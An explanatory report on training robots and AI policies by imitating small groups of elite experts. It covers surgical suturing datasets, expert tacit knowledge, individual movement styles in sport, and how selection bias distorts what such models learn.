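# Training AI on small groups of elite experts: generalization, choice of target, and the limits of imitation

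## How machines learn a skill from expert demonstrations

Imitation learning trains machines on recordings of someone performing a task. It dates from the late 1980s, when researchers built ALVINN, a driving system that turned camera images directly into control commands. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces its spread to robot arms, video games and decisions about medical treatment. The method is harder to apply, and its results are harder to judge, when the people worth copying are the few best surgeons, pilots or athletes.

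JIGSAWS is a public collection of recordings for which eight surgeons each performed a suturing task up to five times with a da Vinci, a surgical robot whose small instruments follow the movements of the surgeon's hands. *What Can Spatiotemporal Characteristics of Movements in RAMIS Tell Us?* (2017) describes the task, in which a surgeon sits at the robot's console and sews a piece of mock tissue on a bench. She picks up the needle with the right instrument, brings it to the incision and drives it through the tissue from one marked point to another. With the left instrument, she draws the needle out on the far side and hands it back to the right. She repeats this three more times without moving the camera. The endoscope filmed at 30 images a second while the robot logged the motion of its instruments in sync with the video, according to *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), a review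 of the field.

Each such recording is a *demonstration*: one performance of a task, stored as a sequence of situations and the actions taken in them. Here the situation is the camera image plus the position of the instruments, and the action is their next movement. The surgeon is the *demonstrator*, the term for anyone whose performances, good or bad, serve as training data. JIGSAWS labels surgeons "expert" if they have more than 100 hours of robotic experience. Two of the eight qualified, and four had fewer than ten hours. *Elite experts*, the small top group of a field by results, rank or peer judgement, are rarer, and hours at a console don't show that a surgeon is one.

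### Copying the actions

The product of training is a *policy*: a rule, nowadays usually a neural network, that maps what the machine observes to what it does. The most direct way to get one is *behavioural cloning*. Engineers cut every demonstration into moments, pair the situation at each moment with the action that followed, and adjust the network until its predictions come close to the recorded actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, treat this as an ordinary regression problem. In symbols:

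$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th recorded situation, $a_i$ is the action the surgeon took in it, and $N$ is the number of such pairs. The policy is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, and $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the action the policy outputs for $s_i$. The loss $\ell$ measures how far apart two actions are, for example by the squared distance between the predicted movement and the surgeon's. The expression $\arg\min_\theta$ means the setting of $\theta$ that makes the average loss smallest, and $\hat{\theta}$ is that setting.

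This formula doesn't account for the wound, so with a squared-distance loss, a millimetre of error in empty air adds as much to the loss as a millimetre of error where the needle enters. It also doesn't account for how many people gave the demonstrations, because $N$ counts moments. At 30 images a second, one minute of sewing yields 1,800 pairs, so a data set can look enormous even if it holds only one person's habits. *FlowScope* (2026), a study of surgical robot policies, began its needle-handover task with 1,889 demonstrations from "one skilled operator".

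When demonstrators act differently in the same situation, the loss function determines how the policy handles the disagreement. With squared error, the best single prediction is the average of the actions recorded in that situation. If one surgeon tilts the needle left at entry and another tilts it right, a policy fitted equally to both will hold it straight, which neither surgeon did. Policies that produce a range of possible actions can keep the two habits separate, but they then need a way to choose between them.

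Another problem is that a policy's small mistakes lead it into situations the surgeon never faced, where it makes larger mistakes. Researchers call this *compounding error*. It is one case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the policy faces in use.

### Actions, goals and results

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same recordings to infer what the expert was trying to achieve. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. Behavioural cloning might teach it to turn right at a certain junction, which does not help at junctions the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning might learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets the expert never used.

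The algorithm learns a *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, which scores each action $a$ in each situation $s$. The function is often a weighted sum of features that the engineer lists beforehand. For a needle pass, these could be the distance from the mark, the sideways pull on the tissue and the time taken. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the surgeon's behaviour scores well against the alternatives, trains a policy to maximize the resulting reward, compares that policy with the surgeon, and repeats. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as learning "why" an expert acts, rather than "how". The recordings never fully determine the "why", because many different reward functions can explain them.

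*Reinforcement learning* can work without a demonstrator. Someone specifies a reward, the policy tries different actions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This suits tasks that have a good simulator, where failure does little harm. Trial and error on a patient is unacceptable, and Gammelli and colleagues add that a policy can exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer didn't intend. Many projects therefore clone expert behavior first and then apply reinforcement learning.

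Training can target the expert's actions, the expert's goal, or a measured result. These may coincide when a surgeon makes a flawless stitch. But suppose the needle slips a little in the instrument's jaws, she pauses to grip it again, and the stitch lands a millimetre off the mark. A policy trained on her actions learns both the pause and the miss. A method that infers her goal should discard both as accidents, provided it correctly infers that she was aiming at the mark and not, for example, trying above all to keep the tissue slack. A policy trained to minimize the distance from the mark wouldn't be rewarded for reproducing either, but it might tear the tissue if the score didn't penalize tearing.

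*SutureBot* (Haworth, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that a robot can copy a demonstrated movement without being accurate. Operators used a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot to record 1,890 demonstrations of parts of a stitch, including 310 needle passes. The team then fine-tuned several versions of $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot model. One learned from the recordings alone, while another also received the intended entry and exit points as coloured dots on the camera image. To measure accuracy, the team marked the targets in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, kept that light off while the robot sewed, and then measured how far each puncture was from its mark.

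The version without dots completed eight of ten passes and missed the entry point by 3.9 mm on average. The version with dots completed six of ten and missed by 1.0 mm. Ten trials each are too few to distinguish eight completions from six, but the gain in accuracy was statistically clear. Both versions had learned by imitation, but the one without dots had no target, so it could only put the needle where the operators had tended to put it, rather than where the particular stitch required.

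Even the distance to the mark is only a partial measure of a stitch's quality. Surgeons also care about bite depth (how much tissue the stitch catches), tissue trauma and suture tension, which Haworth and colleagues leave to future work.

The choice of aim also determines whether a machine can count as better than its teacher. A departure from the expert's actions may be an improvement if the machine is judged by a measured result, but it is always an error if the standard is the actions themselves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not generally designed to outperform the expert, although they list methods that try to.

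### Four senses of generalization

A skill generalizes if it still works in conditions that differ from the recorded demonstrations. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) criticizes robotics research groups for each defining and measuring generalization in their own way. As a remedy, it lists 22 kinds of change, including changes to lighting, camera position, the weight of an object and the robot arm itself. The list does not include a change of human demonstrator. That omission hardly matters for a robot that folds laundry, but it matters for a machine meant to capture expert surgery, because the claim is usually about how experts in general operate, and the data may come from only one or two of them.

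| What is new | Surgery | Flying | Sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another attempt by the same person | A surgeon's fifth stitch, after training on her first four | A recorded pilot's next landing on the same runway | A recorded player's next serve |
| Another person | A surgeon with no stitches in the training data | A pilot from outside the recorded group | A player with no matches in the training data |
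| Another setting | A wound of a different shape, or dimmer light | A crosswind, or an unfamiliar airport | A clay court after training on grass |
| Another body or piece of equipment | A different needle holder or surgical robot | A different type of aircraft | A robot arm in place of a human one |

A patient, in this scheme, belongs to the setting. "Another person" always means another performer of the skill.

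JIGSAWS comes with separate tests for the first two rows, and *SD-Net*, a network that labels surgical gestures and rates skill from video, used both. In a *held-out-trial test*, researchers set aside one attempt by each of the eight surgeons and train on the rest. In a *held-out-person test*, they set aside everything one surgeon did and train on the other seven. The held-out-trial test is much easier because the network has already seen each surgeon several times and can do well by picking up on personal style. A good score on it is therefore little evidence that the network would do well on a new surgeon.

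For the other two rows, Haworth and colleagues trained a smaller network only on their own recordings and tested it as they changed the scene. It picked up the needle in nine trials out of ten on the wound it had trained on. That fell to five on wounds of other shapes, three under darker light from the side, and one when they switched the instruments. The switch did not hurt its performance on another part of the same stitch, driving the needle through the tissue, which it did nine times out of ten, compared with eight before.

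The last row also leaves out a problem that arises before any test. A human expert and a robot have different bodies, and Gammelli and colleagues point out that the robot may be unable to execute what the human did. Surgery at a console avoids this problem because the surgeon's actions are already movements of the robot. A simulator can likewise log a pilot's control inputs. Film of a tennis player shows only how the stroke looks, so someone has to translate it into commands for a machine with different joints.

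### Why elite experts are hard to learn from

The first difficulty is the small number of experts. If two surgeons in a collection count as experts and a researcher holds one out, the training data contain one expert. More stitches from that surgeon will make the estimate of her habits more exact but won't show how far other experts share them. The relevant quantity is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the related ones collected. For questions about new people, it is much closer to the number of surgeons than to the number of stitches.

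Experts' time is also expensive, and the recordings are awkward to make. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the obstacles in surgery: people need years of practice before they can perform the task safely, recording requires ethics review and protection of patient privacy, and outsiders can't easily equip commercial robots to log motion. For more than a decade, the field's main benchmark for surgical manipulation was JIGSAWS, which holds about three hours of recordings. *Open-H-Embodiment* pools 780 hours from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. This greatly reduces the shortage of recordings, but it doesn't ensure that the demonstrators are elite.

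Data sets of elite experts also have a selection bias. They include people who succeeded but leave out people who had the same habits and failed, so nobody can tell from the recordings alone which habits produced the success.

Good performers seldom get into trouble, and a policy trained without examples of trouble doesn't learn how to recover from it. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations, and found recovery from a mistake in only 3.68% of episodes. They attribute a ceiling on imitation to this bias towards clean runs. Even with more than 5,000 demonstrations, the best task-specific policies got a T-shirt onto a hanger only about 75% of the time. *EgoRecovery* (2026) tested the problem directly by starting robots from failed positions, and policies trained only on ordinary successful demonstrations did not solve the task. DROID's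 operators were not elite, so it is only a guess, though a natural one, that elite recordings contain even fewer recoveries.

Engineers respond by deliberately collecting examples of the mistakes that expert demonstrations lack. Haworth and colleagues ran an early policy, noted where it failed, and had operators record 454 demonstrations that begin from those failures, nearly a quarter of the data set. *FlowScope* added 366 human corrections to its operator's 1,889 demonstrations. Both methods need the demonstrator to come back after the first round of training, which is especially hard to arrange with elite experts.

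### The open questions and the evidence on them

How well does a skill learned from a few experts carry over to new people, settings and equipment? Whose behaviour becomes the standard when the experts disagree? When does a machine trained to imitate experts outperform them, or learn the wrong thing from their behaviour?

The evidence comes from five kinds of research. Psychologists and sports scientists have studied how experts differ from one another and how much of their own skill they can put into words, but these studies don't train machines, so they can't show what a machine would learn. Mathematicians have proved how fast copying errors can grow and how much of a goal can be inferred from a recording, under assumptions that may not hold in an operating theatre. Controlled experiments isolate causes by changing only the number or quality of demonstrators, but they use simpler tasks.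 Held-out-person tests give the most direct evidence on whether a skill extends to new people, though often only a handful of people are available to hold out. Trials of working robots, on tissue or against human opponents, measure real-world performance, but a robot that sews or plays well may owe its success to the demonstrations, to later trial and error, or to its hardware.

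## What studies of experts show about how they differ and what they can explain

Experts leave out much of what they do when they explain it. An engineer who wants a machine to sew like an expert surgeon therefore has a reason to record the surgeon at work instead of programming the machine from her explanation.

### What surgeons leave out

*Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview methods for drawing out the knowledge behind a skill. An interviewer takes an expert through a procedure step by step, asking what she does, what choices she has at each decision, and how she knows a step has worked. The education researcher Richard Clark, the surgical educator Maura Sullivan and their colleagues at the University of Southern California used these interviews to measure how much surgeons omit when nobody prompts them.

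For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons, each teaching a junior resident to perform a colonoscopy, an inspection of the large bowel with a flexible camera. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers, and the researchers told them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed the surgeons and compiled a list of 26 essential steps and 14 decisions. In the filmed lessons, the surgeons had mentioned 46% to 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 26% to 50%, and they had covered 25% to 43% of the decisions.

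The list came from interviews with the same surgeons, so they could state the missing items once someone asked the right question. It can't include anything they failed to mention even then. A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), gives some idea of what prompting misses. Three surgeons taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. The researchers interviewed three more surgeons and drew up a reference list of 46 steps. On average, the teachers omitted 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions from their lessons, and they explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In their own interviews, the teachers described 44% of the list unprompted and 66% with prompting. The remaining third may include knowledge they couldn't access, as well as steps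 they don't take themselves, since other surgeons' methods went into the list.

The interviews do recover useful knowledge. For *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (2011), Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues interviewed six trauma surgeons about the same operation and built a lesson from their answers. They then randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to that lesson or the usual one. On a 19-point checklist, the 12 who had the new lesson averaged 17.75 and the other 14 averaged 15.14. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new lesson, because the checklist came from the same interviews and the instructor had been one of the six surgeons.

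Campbell and colleagues merged the six accounts into one "gold standard", which all six experts reviewed. Merging is one way to decide whose behaviour becomes the standard, though the merged procedure might not match what any of the six does in practice. The standard also depends on which experts the researchers ask. Sullivan and colleagues chose three surgeons because work in other fields suggested that two to five were enough, and they acknowledged that different experts might have given different results. Surgical societies in Europe and the United States now recommend larger groups. Their *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* describes interviewing experts, typically more than 15, over three to six months.

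### Tacit knowledge and what recordings miss

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use but can't readily put into words. Sullivan and colleagues attribute the omissions to automation. After years of practice, the steps of a skill run together and no longer need conscious attention, so the surgeon can't recall them when she tries to describe them. A machine built from her rules would lack everything she left out. Surgeons also explained *how* to do a step less often than they mentioned the step, and a robot can't follow an instruction to "pass through the splenic flexure" (a sharp bend in the bowel) unless it knows how.

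A recording captures a surgeon's movements whether or not the surgeon can describe them. Training based on what experts do has also worked for people. *Training Derived from Expert Performers* (Harris and Eccles, 2021) describes a programme for minesweepers based on what the most skilled ones actually did, which differed from the standard instructions. The programme more than doubled the performance of recently trained minesweepers, though these trainees were human and could fill in what it left out.

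Recordings also miss what surgeons feel and which options they consider but reject. One of the 14 decisions in a colonoscopy is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm, but video doesn't show the resistance she feels through the scope. In a cricothyrotomy, she also relies on touch to confirm where to cut. Another colonoscopy decision is whether to give glucagon, a drug that relaxes the bowel. A surgeon who considers it and decides against it looks the same on a recording as one who never thought of it, although only the first would have given it to a patient who needed it.

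It is also hard to tell from athletes' movements what prompted them. Harris and Eccles describe researchers who used eye trackers to see where skilled tennis players looked while returning a serve, and others who hid parts of a baseball pitcher's motion to find which part let skilled batters anticipate the ball. Film of the batter alone would show the swing without the cue. A policy trained on that film may learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the cue, an error called *causal confusion*.

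Engineers can add an eye tracker or a force sensor, but no sensor records the options an expert rejected. Researchers have to ask her about those, and a recording can help her remember. *Dissecting cardiac surgery* (2021) used video clips of heart bypass operations to prompt nine experts in surgery, anaesthesia and running the heart-lung machine, and listed 137 distinct mental processes. Such accounts are hard to check because an expert may explain an action with a sensible reason that played no part at the time, and researchers can't tell from the interview alone whether it did.

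### Recognizing people by their movements

Even a complete recording of a skill shows only how one person performs it, and people's movements differ enough for a computer to tell them apart. Schöllhorn and Bauer (1998), in *Identifying Individual Movement Styles in High Performance Sports*, studied the last fifth of a second of javelin throws. Their film covered eight male finalists from the 1987 world championships, ten world-class heptathletes and 19 women who specialized in the javelin. They described each throw by 34 measurements of the joints and trunk at 51 moments. A neural network compressed these into a path through a three-dimensional grid, and a clustering program grouped throws whose paths lay close together.

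Most athletes contributed one throw, but one woman contributed ten and another six, from different competitions. Each of these two women's throws formed a separate group, although other athletes threw similar distances, and none of the groupings corresponded to distance. Schöllhorn and Bauer report no recognition rate, and their evidence for lasting personal styles comes from those two women, since a single throw can't show what is habitual.

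Later studies had more people and more repetitions. For *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) had 57 healthy people walk ten metres barefoot 20 times each. They tested several kinds of classifier on walks held out from training, and the best identified every walker from joint angles alone. Accuracy from the forces of the feet on the ground ranged from 88.3% to 100%, compared with less than 2% for guessing.

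The differences also last. In *Individuality decoded by running patterns*, Hoitz, von Tscharner and colleagues (2021) trained a network on one day's strides from 50 runners and tested it on strides recorded eight weeks later. It identified the right runner 96.1% of the time, although its accuracy was below 60% for two of them. All 50 were novices, so a distinctive way of moving is not a sign of mastery. A policy could therefore reproduce a champion's mannerisms without her skill.

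*Can Individual Movement Characteristics Across Different Throwing Disciplines Be Identified* (Horst, Janssen and colleagues, 2020) tried to separate the personal part of a movement from the part that the task demands. The researchers filmed seven decathletes from the German junior national team making 57 throws, 19 each with the shot, the discus and the javelin. They tested a classifier on each athlete after training it on the other six, and it identified the event correctly in all 57 throws. When they trained it on two events and tested it on the third, it identified the right athlete in at most 10 of 19 throws (52.6%), compared with 14.3% for guessing. For the javelin, it was right in three to six of 19 throws, depending on which joints it used.

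So these athletes shared the broad form of each event, and each carried a fainter personal style from one event to another. The perfect score is encouraging for learning a skill from a few people and applying it to someone new, but telling a discus throw from a shot put takes much less knowledge than throwing a discus well.

### The same result through different movements

A skilled person's movements also vary from one attempt to the next. In the 1920s, the Soviet physiologist Nikolai Bernstein filmed workers striking a chisel with a hammer and observed that the hammer's path was more consistent than the movements of the joints guiding it. When one joint deviated, others compensated. Bernstein called practice "repetition without repetition", because the worker solves the same problem each time with slightly different movements. In their review of the recognition studies, Horst and colleagues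 note that none had found two identical repetitions, even among movements that were easy to assign to the right person.

This makes behavioural cloning harder. Suppose a good throw requires the shoulder and elbow angles to add up to 150 degrees. An athlete uses 100 and 50 on one throw and 90 and 60 on the next, and both work. A policy that combined the shoulder angle from the first throw with the elbow angle from the second would get 160 and miss. A loss function that scores each joint separately also penalizes a harmless variation, which another joint offsets, as much as a mistake of the same size.

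Not all variation is skilful. In *The use of Kohonen feature maps in the kinematic analysis of rowing*, the novices' strokes varied more than the experts'. *Intra-Individual Differences of Movement Patterns in Javelin Throws* found that top female throwers each used more than one movement pattern, and that the patterns went with different levels of performance. The patterns differed mainly in the trunk and the knee of the bracing leg. Copying all of an elite thrower's throws equally would therefore mix her better technique with her worse one. Adding the distance of each throw to the data would help to separate them.

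### Is there an ideal technique?

Sports biomechanists, who study the mechanics of athletes' movements, disagree about whether such data contain an ideal technique to copy. Some look for one that suits everybody, either by averaging elite athletes' movements into a "standard motion" or by looking across a group for features that go with better results. In cricket, Worthington and colleagues identified four features of fast bowlers' technique, including a straighter front knee at release, that together accounted for 74% of the variation in ball speed. Coaches have used the findings.

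Glazier and Mehdizadeh (2018) object in *Challenging Conventional Paradigms in Applied Sports Biomechanics Research* that a pattern across a group may not hold for a particular member. Straightening the knee might slow down or injure a given bowler, and many elite bowlers lack some of the four features. Studying one athlete's repeated attempts doesn't solve the problem, because her movements usually vary too little to show what a larger change would do.

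Others therefore use computer simulation to look for each athlete's best technique. They build a mathematical model of the athlete's body from measurements of size and strength, and adjust it until it reproduces a recorded performance. Then they search for the combination of muscle forces that would give the best result. Felton and King did this for a teenage fast bowler and predicted that ball speed could rise by 10% to 22%. Glazier and Mehdizadeh point out that very few bowlers in history have reached the higher predicted speed. They doubt that athletes can reliably adopt the techniques such models recommend, because athletes already have ingrained ways of coordinating their bodies.

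Simulation has the advantage that researchers can change one part of a technique and hold everything else fixed. King and Felton argue this with a colleague in a later review, *A Review of Forward-Dynamics Simulation Models for Predicting Optimal Technique* (McErlain-Naylor, King and Felton, 2021). They concede that a model can reproduce a recorded movement correctly and still recommend an invalid one, and they suggest that coaches treat the results as "indicative rather than prescriptive". *In search of sports biomechanics' holy grail* is more pessimistic and concludes that, for most sports skills, modelling is unlikely to identify an individual athlete's best technique in the near future.

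Glazier and Mehdizadeh mainly doubt whether anyone can find an ideal technique and whether the athlete could then use it. Schöllhorn and Bauer take their javelin results as evidence that no common ideal exists. Horst and colleagues doubt that there is an ideal even for an individual athlete, whose movements keep changing with fatigue, emotion and time.

The evidence from the recognition studies is too weak to support either conclusion. A classifier can recognize athletes from small, consistent differences that may be faults or may have no effect on the result. The studies did not test how changing an athlete's technique affects performance, so they can't show whether a difference is a useful adaptation, a harmless quirk or a bad habit.

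In a comment on Glazier and Mehdizadeh's paper, Carson and Collins (2019) agree that researchers should study individuals but say this isn't new, since most studies of refining an athlete's established technique already follow single cases. They would give a larger role to coaches, who know the athlete and can help judge whether an oddity in her technique is an error or part of why she succeeds. Anyone training an AI on recordings of her also needs to judge which oddities are errors and which help her succeed.

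### What this means for a model trained on a few people

If one technique is best for everybody, averaging the experts makes sense. Their individual quirks would tend to cancel out, and adding more experts would bring the average closer to the ideal, provided they didn't all share the same fault.

If each athlete has her own best technique, an average of their techniques may not suit anyone. It would be safer to keep each demonstrator's data separate, or to copy only one demonstrator. Even then, a robot with a different body would need its own technique.

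If nobody can identify an ideal technique, similarity to an expert's movements is a poor measure of quality. Engineers would have to judge the machine by its results and let it reach them in more than one way.

Robotic surgery is a more promising case for a common standard than javelin throwing, because surgeons at the same type of console control the same instruments, whatever their arm length. Expert surgeons do have some things in common. *Analysis of the Structure of Surgical Activity* (Vedula, Malpani and colleagues, 2016) compared 135 knots tied by 18 surgeons and found that experts used fewer gestures than novices. But people can still use the same equipment differently, as pilots have done when flying the same flight plan in a simulator.

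## Who is counted as an expert and recorded

Before training a model to imitate experts, developers have to decide who counts as an expert. This decision limits what the model can learn, because it can't learn from people nobody recorded.

### Results, ranks, credentials and hours

Psychologists who study expertise prefer to measure people's performance on standard tasks rather than rely on credentials, education or other people's estimates (Ullén, Hambrick and Mosing, 2016). *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (Mosing, Madison and colleagues, 2014) uses a common definition of expertise, "consistently superior performance" on tasks that represent the field.

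Chess comes close to that ideal. Each player's rating rises and falls with their results. On Lichess, a chess site, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Few fields have such an accepted scale, and McAbee (2018) says experts are often labelled in an "arbitrary and ad hoc" way. McAbee also warns that comparing a group of experts with a group of novices can exaggerate how strongly a trait correlates with skill, because skill varies more in such a sample than in the population. JIGSAWS is such a sample, since it mixes experts with near-beginners.

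People who agree to judge experts by results can still disagree about which results count. The psychologist Anders Ericsson defined an expert musician as someone "who had competed in national competitions with good outcomes", a definition that Macnamara (2016) discusses in a reply to him. This definition would exclude a fine orchestral player who never entered a competition. Rank is also an imperfect measure because it depends on who else is competing. Credentials usually show that someone once met a minimum standard, so they distinguish surgeons from other people better than they distinguish the best surgeons from the rest.

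Hours of practice are easy to count, which may be why JIGSAWS uses them, but they can't stand in for a measurement of skill. Mosing and colleagues call the popular threshold of 10,000 hours arbitrary, since one group of expert violinists had averaged 5,000 by age 20 and older experts may have far more than 10,000. In their own study of 10,500 Swedish twins, identical twins who had practised music for different amounts of time were equally good at telling rhythms, melodies and pitches apart. The study tested listening, and practice may well matter more for playing an instrument.

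### Peer ratings of surgeons

Surgeons have no equivalent of a chess rating, and their patients' outcomes depend partly on how ill the patients were. Other surgeons can instead watch them operate and rate their skill. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, tested whether such ratings relate to patients' outcomes. Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for weight loss. At least ten peers, who did not know whose video they were watching, rated each one from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the ratings with the outcomes of 10,343 patients, after adjusting complication rates for the patients' risks.

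Average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8, and the differences between the lowest-rated and highest-rated quarters of the surgeons were large:

| Outcome | Lowest-rated quarter | Highest-rated quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Further operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

This is good evidence that experienced surgeons can recognize something that matters, even from a single video that the rated surgeon chose. But each quarter contained only five surgeons, so the effective sample size is much closer to 20 than to 10,343. The study also didn't assign patients or techniques at random, so the best-rated surgeons may have had better teams, for example.

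A letter to the journal, also titled *Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), objected that gastric bypass has a fairly standard technique and that the finding might not hold for other operations. It did hold less well for sleeve gastrectomy, another weight-loss operation, which removes part of the stomach. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* found no significant relationship between peer ratings and overall complication rates, although the top-rated surgeons had fewer obstructions, haemorrhages and repeat operations.

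The top-rated surgeons in that study also made different choices. 83.3% reinforced the staple line and 83.3% checked their work with an endoscope, while no one in the comparison group did either. Their ratings might therefore reflect manual skill, their choice of procedure or both. Engineers can reasonably use peer ratings to choose whom to record, but an overall score doesn't show which parts of the recording are worth copying.

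### From good performers to the best

In their *Science* review *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) argue that the factors that distinguish good performers from average ones may not distinguish the best from the good. They combined 19 data sets covering 34,839 top adult performers in sport, science, classical music, chess and other fields, and compared them with 66 studies of young people and of adults below elite level.

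Among junior athletes, the better performers had started their main sport earlier, practised it more and played fewer other sports. But among senior athletes, world-class athletes had started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and spent more time on other sports, an average of two over nine years. Nobel laureates had likewise worked across more disciplines than winners of national awards, and had taken longer to get their first professorship.

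Chess players ranked in the world's top three were, on average, 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points weaker at age 14. The two groups were small, with 15 and nine players respectively. Under the standard rating formula, a 48-point lead gives an expected score of about 57%, so the difference in peak strength is small compared with the chance variation in the results of a few games.

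The review also found that nearly 90% of international-level junior and senior athletes were different people. Early success was still a strong predictor, since athletes who reached international junior championships had about 49 times the odds of reaching senior ones. But they made up less than 1% of young athletes, so most senior internationals came from the rest, and a project that recorded only star juniors would miss them.

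These findings are about careers, so they don't show that trends in technique reverse among the very best performers, but they make it risky to assume that the trends continue. For instance, expert surgeons use fewer gestures than novices when tying knots, and a model that extended this trend would rate the surgeon with the fewest gestures as the best. If the very best surgeons add a gesture to check the knot, the model would give them a lower rating.

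Critics soon argued that the reversal came from how the review selected people. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes the researcher Michel Nivard, who agrees that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the population but calls the negative slope among the elite "the mechanical consequence of selection". Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents, accepts the finding that young stars and adult stars are mostly different people, but warns that a negative correlation within an elite-only sample can't show that early success or early specialization is harmful.

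Güllich and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that neither a restricted range of performance nor the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones would produce a *negative* relationship or predictors that point in opposite directions. However, selection can have effects other than restricting the range.

### How selection creates a trade-off

Suppose surgeons' speed and precision are unrelated and normally distributed. Each trait is scored in standard deviations from the average, the two scores are added, and only the top 1% of surgeons are recorded, those with totals above about 3.29. A surgeon with a speed score of 3 then needs a precision score of only about 0.3 to be recorded, while one with a speed score of 1 needs about 2.3. Among the recorded surgeons, the faster ones therefore tend to be less precise.

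The size of the effect follows from the sum of the two traits, $S$, and their difference, $D$. Both start with a variance of 2. Selecting on the sum cuts its variance to about 0.194 and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged. The correlation between speed and precision in the selected group is then

$$r = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)-\operatorname{Var}(D)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)+\operatorname{Var}(D)} = \frac{0.194-2}{0.194+2} \approx -0.82$$

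A model trained on this group would predict that a surgeon who is one unit faster is 0.82 units less precise, even though speed and precision are uncorrelated among surgeons in general. An engineer who trusted the model might slow a robot down to make it more precise, with no benefit. The same distortion can hide real relationships. If speed and precision had a correlation of +0.82 among all surgeons, they would look unrelated in the top 1%.

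The example doesn't fully explain the negative correlation between early and adult performance in *Science*, though. Within the selected group, speed and precision each still correlate positively with the total, at about 0.30, down from 0.71 among all surgeons. The negative correlation must have a further cause. Early success might itself help people enter or stay in the elite group, for instance by winning them a place in a squad, so that late developers appear in the data only if they become exceptional.

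*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a preprint, uses simulations and long-term data from chess and athletics to show that selection alone can weaken or reverse the link between a predictor and performance. The size of the effect depends on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. The review is therefore weak evidence that the route to the top really changes. Under either explanation, a relationship measured among the best may not hold for other performers, and vice versa.

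### Who is missing from the data

Data sets also leave people out for reasons unrelated to skill. "Invisible Sportswomen" (Cowley, Olenick and colleagues, 2021) examined 5,261 studies from sport and exercise journals and found that 34% of the participants were female. It also found that 31% of the studies included only men, and 6% included only women. Most participants were not elite, but someone assembling data on elite athletes from past research would start with that imbalance.

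The eight elite chess players Hanna (2026) modelled individually in *Amadeus* are all men. Hanna chose them because they had played one another often, which the experiment required. Their sex is poor evidence of how well women can play chess. Chassy analysed the ratings of 140,367 active players and found that men had higher ratings overall, but that at the age of peak performance, women tended to match men in average rating and in the proportion of experts.

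All eight JIGSAWS surgeons were right-handed, so a policy trained on their stitches would have no example of a left-handed surgeon driving the needle with the other instrument. Birkmeyer's 20 surgeons all worked in one American state and belonged to a programme for improving care, so the study left out surgeons who avoid such programmes. Software that rates surgeons automatically can add further biases.

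Body size may be the hardest gap to fill in sport, because competition selects for it. A short basketball player has to be unusually skilful to turn professional. So in recordings of professionals, being short may be correlated with better ball handling even if it doesn't cause it, just as speed was correlated with imprecision among the selected surgeons. Recording more professionals would make the estimate of that misleading correlation more precise, but removing it requires recording people who weren't selected in the same way.

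### Whose behaviour becomes the target

After recording the experts, engineers have to choose what the model should reproduce. The simplest target is one person, but the model then copies that person's faults too. Averaging several people may cancel some of those faults, but it works badly when their actions are incompatible.

Another option is to copy only the best performer, which makes sense when the measure of "best" is reliable. If the ranking is based on only a few attempts, the top performer was probably lucky as well as skilled, and would probably do less well next time. This problem gets worse with more candidates, because there are more chances for someone to get lucky. Measuring the leading candidates again before recording them would help.

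A panel's judgement can be used instead of anyone's actual behaviour. For *Peer Assessment of Operative Videos with Sleeve Gastrectomy*, 30 surgeons each volunteered a video of a typical operation, and at least ten peers judged each of nine manoeuvres, such as where the surgeon placed the stapler. A surgeon's score was the percentage of manoeuvres rated "optimal". A score for each manoeuvre is more useful for training than an overall rating because it shows which part of the operation to change.

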